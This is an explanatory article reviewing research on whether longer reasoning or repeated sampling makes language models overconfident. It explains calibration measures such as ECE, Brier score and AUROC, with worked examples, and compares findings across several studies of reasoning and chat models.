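# When longer deliberation makes language models more certain than they should be

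## What does it mean for a language model to be too certain?

A language model is too certain when its confidence in its answers is higher than the share of those answers that are right. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, or answer the same question many times and pick the most common answer. Both methods use extra computation and have made models much better at mathematics and programming. They also change how certain a model appears, and can raise its confidence in an answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

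Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) give an example in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, what year the Toronto computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. They told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". At the low effort setting, the model wrote a few lines, considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, and declined to answer, which researchers call abstention. At the high setting, it wrote about thirty short paragraphs in which it considered 2008 and 2004, arrived at "maybe in 2005", kept returning to that year, and ended at "fairly sure it's 2005". It then answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

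The model had no search tool, so it gained no new evidence between "maybe" and "fairly sure". It had only its own text, which by then included an invented line from Mylopoulos's CV and an invented entry in a list on the AAAI website. The model had also written that the first AAAI Fellows dated from 2001, which would have ruled out the correct answer. One question put to one small model can't show how often this happens, and "fairly sure" isn't a measurement. To generalize, researchers need a number for confidence and a way to compare it with whether the answers are correct.

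### Writing before answering

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the user's question and all the text so far. It then picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. A guess made early in the response therefore becomes part of the input for later steps, even if it was a bad guess.

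A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Older models would write one if the user asked them to work step by step. A reasoning model writes one by default because its developers trained it to, typically with reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs which score well). In its traces, the model tends to try an approach, check it, drop it, and go back.

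A trace that wanders can lower a model's confidence as well as raise it. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, interrupted one model's trace at successive points and made the model give an answer and a confidence level each time. The answer was always "Cleisthenes", which was correct. Confidence rose when the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when it suggested Pericles as an alternative, and rose again when it rejected him. The drift in the Mylopoulos trace is therefore possible in a long trace, but not inevitable.

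Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and one of the two main ways to increase it is to make a single reasoning trace longer. Some developers offer an effort setting (low, medium, high), and others let the user set a thinking budget in tokens. With open models, experimenters can also extend the trace by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's reasoning on short factual questions went from about 300 tokens to about 3,300.

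The other way to extend deliberation is to run the model many times on the same question and collect the answers. Self-consistency, the simplest version, returns the most common answer. The two methods affect confidence differently because an early guess in one long trace can influence everything after it, while the model generates each separate sample without access to the others.

### Four readings of confidence

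**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase. Yoon and colleagues used ten bands from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". This measure works with any model, including commercial ones that don't expose their internal probabilities, which is largely why so many studies use it.

A model's stated confidence can be an unreliable measure of its certainty, though. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. Yet when they could pass on a question, with one point for a right answer and a two-point penalty for a wrong one, they passed on 26.8% of those high-confidence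 items. The numbers also barely correlated with the models' answers on a five-label scale from "certain" to "no idea" (a rank correlation of 0.126, where 1 would mean the same ordering). These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may well be more consistent. There is also some doubt about what stated confidence tracks. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that it is more closely related to whether a model will later stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right, including in reasoning models.

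**Answer probability** is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, given everything before them. For an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is a product:

P(answer | question, trace) = P(y₁ | question, trace) × P(y₂ | question, trace, y₁) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684. Longer answers get lower products because they have more tokens, so many studies average over the tokens instead. In either case, the token probabilities are conditional on the reasoning trace. If the trace already contains 2005 as its answer, the token "2005" will have a high probability.

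**Agreement rate** is the share of independently sampled answers that match the most common one. If seven samples out of ten end in the same answer, the rate is 0.7. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take ten times the computation of one, and samples from one model can contain the same mistake.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. It usually takes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. What the value means depends on the labels used in training. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained probes to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, while Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree. Ghosh and colleagues also compared their probes with a simple classifier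 that saw only the words of the question. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, the probe did no better than this classifier at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared. A probe may therefore be detecting the kind of question, and little about the model's own state.

Some studies combine stated confidence with answer probability. They show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of the token "yes" as the model's confidence.

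These measures of certainty can move in opposite directions on the same text. Tran had a user ask Qwen2.5-7B to answer a question again. Accuracy stayed flat and stated confidence fell, but the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. The probe's reading rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times. The trigger was a follow-up message, not a longer reasoning trace, and the probe result did not hold on new questions for four of the other five models. But reasoning can produce a similar split. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared models that answer questions about images, with and without a reasoning trace. Answer probabilities rose with the trace whether the answer was right or wrong, but agreement rates and the "yes" probability did not rise systematically.

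So two papers can report opposite effects of reasoning on "confidence" and both be correct, which is one reason studies of longer thinking disagree.

### Calibration, and the numbers that measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. No real model is perfectly calibrated, so researchers measure how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy.

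The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. A positive gap means the model is too certain overall. However, overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. If a model states 90% confidence on half its questions and 50% on the other half, and gets 70% right in each half, its gap is zero even though its confidence is off by 20 points in both halves.

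Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin, and averaging these with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total number of answers. The model in the last paragraph has an ECE of 0.20. When a model is overconfident in every bin, the gaps don't cancel across bins, so ECE equals the overconfidence gap. This happened in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), where a model forecast which of 100 mathematical conjectures it could settle. Both measures were about 0.51, meaning the model overestimated its chance of success by about 51 percentage points on average.

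ECE has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also depends on the choice of bins. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the same probe scored 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten on the same 842 questions, so small differences in ECE between papers probably mean very little. A reliability diagram shows more than ECE because it plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

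The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared error of the confidence, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving its honest probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the standard way to split the score into three terms:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

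Reliability is a squared version of calibration error. Resolution rewards the model for giving different confidence to easy and hard cases. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy, a, and equals a(1 − a), which is largest when the model is right half the time.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is a perfect ordering, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that reading a signal the wrong way round turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28.

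AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their level, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes two hypothetical systems that are each right 65% of the time, one always reporting 65% confidence and the other always 99%. Their AUROC is identical, but their calibration errors are 0 and 0.34. A company that reviews only answers with confidence of 90% or less would review every answer from the first system and none from the second.

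### Two worked examples

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. After longer thinking, it states 97% on each and gets 82 right. Now suppose a different model states 95% confidence on every question, and longer thinking improves its accuracy from 60% to 90%.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with rising confidence, before | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.1700 | 0.5 |
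| Model with rising confidence, after | 97% | 82% | 0.15 | 0.1701 | 0.5 |
| Model that always states 95%, before | 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| Model that always states 95%, after | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.5 |

For the model with rising confidence, ECE gets worse by half while the Brier score hardly moves. Because the model gives every answer the same confidence, resolution is zero and the Brier score is the squared gap plus a(1 − a). It goes from 0.0100 + 0.1600 = 0.1700 to 0.0225 + 0.1476 = 0.1701, because the increase from the extra overconfidence almost exactly cancels the decrease from the two extra right answers. Longer thinking would therefore appear to have no effect in a paper that reported only the Brier score, but would appear harmful in one that reported only ECE.

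The model that always states 95% improves on both measures, but its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.05 only because its accuracy moves closer to 95%. It still gives its wrong answers the same confidence as its right ones, so its confidence doesn't help tell them apart and AUROC stays at 0.5.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell as accuracy rose, in one case with a correlation of −1. They explain that an overconfident model that always gives high confidence will get a lower ECE if it answers more questions correctly. So a drop in ECE on an easier benchmark, or after a gain in accuracy, is weak evidence that a model's confidence has become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

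ECE can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the earlier model, with 80 right answers out of 100 and an average confidence of 90%, states 95% on every right answer and 70% on every wrong one. Its confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and its Brier score improves from 0.170 to 0.100. But its ECE worsens from 0.10 to 0.18, because 70% is far too high for answers that are never right.

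Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this on 842 questions, where the models were right about 28% of the time. Stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement rate (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement rate had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Once calibrated, stated confidence mostly stayed near the average success rate. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning also does well on ECE, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

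### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Longer thinking makes models overconfident" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a model's confidence rises with longer deliberation, as in the Mylopoulos trace. A researcher needs only the confidence before and after to establish this. The rise may not be a problem. If longer deliberation takes a model from 60% accuracy to 90%, its confidence should rise too.

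A stronger claim is that confidence rises more than accuracy. Testing it requires measuring both on the same questions, with confidence measured the same way each time. The model whose confidence rose from 90% to 97% fits this claim, since its accuracy rose by only two points. Whether such a change worsens calibration depends on where the model started. A model that stated 60% confidence while getting 80% of answers right would at first become better calibrated if its confidence rose faster than its accuracy.

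The most serious claim is that confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Testing this requires a ranking measure such as AUROC, because neither the overconfidence gap nor ECE can establish it. A model can be overconfident and still rank its answers fairly well. In the conjecture study, the model overestimated itself by about 51 points, yet its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.718, though with so few successes the plausible range was 0.41 to 0.91. Calibration and ranking can also worsen together. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic questions, ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Ranking got worse but did not collapse, and in other subjects both measures often improved after solving.

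Answer probability comes closest to a collapse in ranking. Welch and colleagues score ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is a random ordering and 1 a perfect one. On visual mathematics questions, asking one model to reason first raised its accuracy from about 64% to 70% but cut the score for answer probability from 0.432 to 0.219. In a reasoning model from the same family, that score was 0.011, which is almost random. The score for agreement rate rose, from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.684 with it.

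If the answers a model gives with 97% confidence are consistently right only 82% of the time, users can learn this from past results and treat 97% as 82%. But no rescaling can separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both 97% confidence.

Even a good AUROC can be misleading. Most studies compute it across many different questions, so a confidence score can do well by being high on easy questions and low on hard ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested this with five reasoning models and four scores built from token probabilities. The scores were generally better at predicting which questions a model would get right than at identifying the right answer among several to the same question. Choosing between two traces about John Mylopoulos, one answering 2005 and the other 1993, is the kind of task the scores were worse at.

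## Do reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than models that answer at once?

Reasoning models often state their confidence more accurately than models that answer at once, and the strongest evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues. They compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families on six sets of 1,000 questions each, and report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. All the models had open weights and about 32 billion parameters.

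The chat models also reasoned before answering, since every model was told to work through the question step by step, assess its confidence in the answer, and pick one of the ten confidence bands. The study therefore compares short, direct reasoning with long, meandering reasoning. Some of the reasoning models tended to skip the self-assessment, so the experimenters inserted an opening sentence to make them do it. Chat models that got a separate turn for self-assessment still did worse than the reasoning models.

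Two of the question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions on which reasoning does little for accuracy. They are the most useful part of the study because accuracy gains can't explain much of a fall in ECE there. On TriviaQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.129, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 72.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.042. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the second model by training a Qwen2.5 model on reasoning traces from its much larger R1, a process known as distillation. A pair of models from the GLM family provides even better evidence that accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its chat counterpart, yet it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

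The Qwen chat model put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence bands. R1-Distill spread its answers over more bands, and when it stated more than 60%, its confidence was close to its accuracy. But it rarely stated less than 55%. This had little effect on its calibration on TriviaQA but a large one on NonambigQA, where only 49% of its answers were right and its ECE was 0.195.

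On the other four question sets, which come from difficult multiple-choice exams, the reasoning models were usually more accurate as well, so the results are harder to interpret. On the mathematics part of the SuperGPQA exam, R1-Distill's ECE was 0.115 lower than the chat model's, but its accuracy was 10.7 points higher, which could account for almost all of the drop in ECE.

Two problems also weaken the figure of 33 out of 36. For the exam questions, the count uses the Brier score and AUROC but leaves out ECE, which was slightly worse for R1-Distill than for the chat model on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). The preprint also gives identical results, to three decimal places, for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, on all six question sets, so at least one set of results is presumably a copying error. Without those two models, and with ECE included, the reasoning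 models still did better on every measure in 20 of 24 combinations.

A bigger worry is that the calibration result depends on how the experimenters asked for confidence. When they replaced the ten bands with a probability between 0 and 1, R1-Distill's advantage in ECE almost vanished on TriviaQA (0.184 against 0.195) and reversed slightly on NonambigQA (0.380 against 0.374). Its advantage in ranking grew, with an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.735 on TriviaQA and 0.770 against 0.672 on NonambigQA. So the reasoning model was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in both formats, but its stated confidence was close to its accuracy only when it chose from bands.

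### Which part of the reasoning helps?

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether confidence generally becomes better calibrated during the trace, by interrupting each trace as in their Cleisthenes example. They cut each trace at every 10% of its tokens, from 0% to 100%, and used the factual questions because accuracy on them stays fairly stable when a trace stops early. In the reasoning models, nearly every calibration measure improved steadily as the traces got longer. The chat models showed no consistent gain, and when there was a clear trend, calibration usually got worse. On NonambigQA, the chat models' Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

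To find out what causes the improvement, the experimenters edited R1-Distill's traces and had the model read the edited traces and state its confidence again. In one edit, they removed the model's assessment of its own confidence. They used GPT-4.1 for the other two edits. In one, it removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In the other, it removed the alternatives and backtracking, keeping only what directly supported the final answer.

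| Trace that R1-Distill read | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No self-assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace at all | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the self-assessment from the reasoning trace made little difference. Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no trace, while accuracy stayed at 73%. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence is accurate because it considers other answers and goes back over earlier steps.

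That's plausible, but the edit removed hedges as well as alternatives. In the printed example, the question is which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. In the original trace, the model considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway before settling on Denmark, and ends "fairly confident" but not certain. The edited trace is a few sentences in favour of Denmark, with no hedges. Removing hedges alone accounts for about half of the increase in ECE, so some of the damage from the third edit probably comes from lost hedges too. A model that reads a one-sided case for an answer might also well state high confidence in it, whatever reasoning produced the answer.

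Without hedges, ECE got worse but AUROC improved. On TriviaQA, the model stated either 95% or 65% almost every time. It was too confident overall, but its 95% answers were generally right and its 65% answers generally wrong. Hedging seems to have lowered the model's confidence to about the right level without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a larger study of traces, gives some support to this. It examined 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training models to think at length makes them correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often. But admissions of uncertainty were often either unrelated to whether the answer was right or more common when it was wrong. Only in the second case do they help a reader spot wrong answers.

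Chat models can get some of the benefit from examples. Yoon and colleagues showed chat models three of R1-Distill's traces and asked them to reason the same way. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4 and from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5. The starting figure for GLM-4 exaggerates the gain because it comes from a two-turn prompt that suited the model badly. With the ordinary prompt, GLM-4's ECE was 0.084. In the NeurIPS abstract, Yoon and colleagues describe the experiment as "fully isolating slow thinking" as the source of the gains. That seems too strong, since the examples also contained hedges that the models could copy.

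Yoon and colleagues extended this kind of thinking by adding "Wait" to the end of finished traces, but calibration did not reliably improve. The amount of reasoning therefore seems to matter less than its content, although this test was small compared with later experiments on thinking budgets.

### Is the confidence in the text?

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked whether a model's stated confidence comes from an internal sense of uncertainty that it can report directly, or whether the model has to write out several possible answers first and base its confidence on that text. They tested what they call DeepSeek R1-32B, the same R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that Yoon and colleagues used, on 270 questions divided roughly evenly between facts and mathematics.

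The researchers fixed the length of the trace in advance, from zero to about 3,500 tokens. If the model reached the limit, they cut it off, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. With no trace, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With a few hundred tokens, AUROC reached 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. The factual questions are again more informative, because accuracy on them barely changed. A 200-token trace raised it only from 51% to 53%, while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

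Podolak and Verma's result is compatible with the "Wait" test by Yoon and colleagues, who added text after the model had finished. Most of the gain Podolak and Verma found came in the first few hundred tokens, which a reasoning model would usually write anyway, although mathematics needed longer traces. Their prompt also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so some of the gain may come from that instruction.

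Podolak and Verma describe these gains as better calibration, but AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Even with a trace, the model stated about 95% confidence on average when it was right and about 80% when it was wrong. Its accuracy was 63%, so its average confidence of roughly 89% was about 26 points too high.

The AUROC scores may be inflated too. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score that depended only on how hard each question was and ignored the answer, and it got an AUROC of 0.83. Podolak and Verma's questions ranged from school arithmetic to AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, so differences in difficulty could have raised their scores considerably.

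Their most interesting experiment used a second model as a reader. GPT-4o-mini read the trace, listed the candidate answers in it, and gave a probability that each would be DeepSeek's final answer. From these probabilities, the experimenters computed the reader's uncertainty as an entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the reader gave to candidate i. H is zero when the reader is sure which answer is coming and larger when several seem possible. With the longest traces, the reader's uncertainty predicted DeepSeek's mistakes about as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851). When the reader had no trace to read, its scores were only weakly related to DeepSeek's.

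Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no uncertainty it can report directly and must bring the uncertainty out by writing. The reader experiment shows that the text contains a useful signal, but not that the signal originates there. If the model did have some internal sense of doubt, that doubt could easily lead it to write more alternatives and hedges, and the reader would then do just as well. The two scores were also about equally useful, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful.

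The model's stated confidence was nearly useless when it had to answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. That result is better evidence for their view, at least for this model.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Different ways of training reasoning models seem to affect their confidence differently. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models, distilled models, and models given reinforcement learning after distillation. Its 32B series used the same Qwen chat model and R1-Distill as the other two studies, plus Skywork-OR1, which is R1-Distill with further training on mathematics. The paper also compared DeepSeek's full-size chat and reasoning models, V3 and R1.

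All the models stated their confidence as a percentage. AIME and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) require reasoning, while SimpleQA and FreshQA mostly test facts. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 9.7% / 0.752 | 39.4% / 0.411 | 5.3% / 0.623 | 35.2% / 0.438 |
| R1-Distill-32B (distilled) | 65.7% / 0.240 | 62.6% / 0.217 | 7.3% / 0.702 | 36.3% / 0.483 |
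| Skywork-OR1-32B (reinforcement learning) | 51.3% / 0.183 | 63.6% / 0.174 | 6.8% / 0.624 | 36.2% / 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 23.0% / 0.570 | 48.5% / 0.354 | 21.4% / 0.515 | 52.4% / 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 68.0% / 0.136 | 68.7% / 0.082 | 29.7% / 0.324 | 53.5% / 0.299 |

On the reasoning tasks, distillation cut ECE sharply, but higher accuracy can explain most of the drop. The chat model's figures on AIME imply an average confidence of up to 85%. If that average had stayed at 85% while accuracy rose to 65.7%, the gap would have been about 0.19, which is smaller than R1-Distill's actual ECE of 0.240. There is better evidence that distillation improved how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, since AUROC on AIME rose from 0.695 to 0.813.

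The gain from reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to higher accuracy. Skywork-OR1 was less accurate than R1-Distill on AIME and only one point more accurate on GPQA-Diamond, yet its ECE was lower on both. ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap, so Skywork-OR1's average stated confidence on AIME can't have been above about 70%. Its AUROC there was 0.928. In the 14B series, where the reinforcement learning was on programming, the gains on science questions were smaller, and ECE on GPQA-Diamond fell from 0.244 to 0.225.

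On factual questions, however, distillation raised ECE in both the 14B and the 32B series. Reinforcement learning reversed almost all of that increase at 32B but very little of it at 14B. Only the full-size R1 had a clearly lower ECE than its chat counterpart.

The distilled models also rarely declined to answer. Across the two factual sets, the 32B chat model declined 2,492 times, R1-Distill 76 times and Skywork-OR1 63 times. DeepSeek-V3 declined 480 times and R1 81 times. Zeng and colleagues excluded unattempted questions from their ECE figures, so the reasoning models might look worse only because they attempted harder questions. To check, the researchers compared the models in each series on the questions that all of them had attempted. At 32B, accuracy was about 17% for all three models, but ECE was still higher for R1-Distill (0.640) than for Skywork-OR1 (0.600) and the chat model (0.591).

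The reasoning models also attempted questions that the chat model had declined. R1-Distill got only 3.7% of these right, so the chat model was right to decline them. R1-Distill's ECE on them was 0.717, which means it stated around 70% confidence on questions it almost always got wrong. The full-size R1 did better on the questions V3 had declined, but still got only 11.4% right. Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1, by contrast, declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated on them.

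Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill was better calibrated than the Qwen chat model on factual questions, while Zeng and colleagues, comparing the same two models, found that it was worse. The format for stating confidence probably explains part of the difference. Zeng and colleagues asked for percentages, and R1-Distill's advantage in ECE also mostly vanished when Yoon and colleagues asked for plain probabilities. Zeng and colleagues also used much harder questions. R1-Distill was right on 73% of TriviaQA and 7% of SimpleQA, and a model that rarely states confidence below 55% can look well calibrated on the first but not on the second. It also matters that models could decline to answer in only one of the studies.

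Prompting doesn't seem to fix reasoning models' poor calibration. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate turn after the answer, expected calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.506 for the chat model and 0.725 for R1-Distill.

### Newer and larger models

All three studies rely on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so they are less independent than they appear. This makes tests on other models more valuable, especially commercial ones, because those are the models most people are using when they see a stated confidence.

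The closest thing to a replication is *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their plans in advance and compared five reasoning models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with six chat models. In one test, LifeEval, they gave each model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true probability from US life tables, so they could control how hard each question was.

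The reasoning models and chat models guessed about equally well, with average scores of 54.2% and 52.8%, where the best possible score was 56.8%. But the reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5%, while the chat models stated 66.5%. Their average expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.037 and 0.150, and even the worst reasoning model had a lower ECE than the best chat model. The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence much more as the questions got harder.

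The reasoning and chat models weren't matched pairs, and some of the chat models were older and smaller. The closest match was DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which had ECEs of 0.124 and 0.031. LifeEval is also an unusually favourable test for reasoning models, because a model that remembers roughly how mortality rises with age can calculate the right confidence, which it can't do for a question like the one about John Mylopoulos.

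*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that answer probability often separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in chat models. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven cases. This may reflect a weakness of answer probability more than a strength of stated confidence, because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along the whole trace and the probability of the final answer captures only part of it.

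There is some evidence that the training method still matters in newer models. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether the certainty of a model's wording matches its internal confidence. Across seven models, distillation and reasoning training had different effects. Distillation could change a model's internal confidence without a matching change in how decisive its wording was.

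*TRAPSBench* (2026) compared models with and without thinking on questions about videos, some of which had no answer. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline these unanswerable questions more often, by 4 to 13 percentage points depending on the dataset, but with the standard prompt it made Qwen3-VL decline them less often. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a smaller thinking budget barely changed its overall calibration score, but the share of its unsupported answers that relied on things not in the video rose from 87% to 96%.

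## What happens to stated confidence when the same model thinks longer?

Researchers can test the effect of longer thinking by asking one model the same questions at different thinking budgets or effort settings. Comparing a reasoning model with a chat model is a worse test because the two also differ in training, so it can't isolate the effect of longer thinking. Keeping the budget fixed and checking whether confidence or accuracy varies with the length of the model's reasoning traces takes less compute. But it is much less reliable, because the model determines how long it thinks and tends to think longer about harder questions.

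Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, got opposite results from the budget and length designs. They asked models to forecast figures such as the silver supply deficit for 2025, and to give a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. In the main test, the models could search a collection of news articles for as many rounds as they wanted. Coverage, the share of ranges that contained the true figure, was about 86% for forecasts made after one round and 65% for those made after five, so the models were more overconfident when they had searched longer. But raising the effort setting improved coverage in three of the four models tested. Qin and Andriushchenko think the models searched longer on harder questions, and that the difficulty lowered coverage.

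### Why wrong answers tend to have longer traces

A hard question makes a model write more, makes it more likely to be wrong, and probably lowers its confidence. Long traces will therefore correlate with errors and low confidence even if length has no effect on either. *U-Space* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks, the median trace for wrong answers was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as for right ones, although the lengths overlapped a lot.

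Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, used trace length as a confidence score, with shorter traces counting as more confident. They tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, including R1-Distill and Skywork-OR1, on ten datasets. On average, length ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did, with AUROCs within 0.03 of each other for every model. For OpenThinker2-32B, length had an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA but only 0.62 on SuperGPQA. Adding the two signals beat either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons on the 32B models.

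A long trace is a useful warning sign and takes no extra work to collect. But a shorter trace wouldn't necessarily have produced a better answer, because the model may have thought longer on a question it was already likely to get wrong.

Devic and colleagues checked whether difficulty explains the whole relationship between trace length and errors. They took 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty and compared traces within each level. Length still predicted errors better than chance, so difficulty as GPT-4o rates it can't explain the whole relationship. But a question can be unusually hard for one particular model, and a model can get stuck on a question it would normally find easy. Either problem would produce both the long trace and the error.

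Their other results suggest that length mostly reflects how often a model hesitates. They counted words such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's choice of next word was most uncertain. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting occurrences of the 50 most uncertain words gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", gave 0.724, though the researchers picked the best word for each dataset after seeing the results.

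Training could also create the link between length and errors. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides the training signal for each response by the response's length, so a wrong answer is penalized less per token if it is long. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model with and without this division. Length became a slightly better predictor of errors in both cases, so the division can't be the main cause. Its average AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with the division and 0.591 without it. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 and 0.569, respectively. The training was short and on mathematics, but in this case reinforcement learning made stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

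Devic and colleagues also conclude that length becomes informative only after reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* disputes this. On the MATH-500 benchmark, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in reasoning models and 0.878 in the others, and Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, scored highest. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction. They also found that the signal's score fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 in all eight models on benchmarks other than the one they fitted it on.

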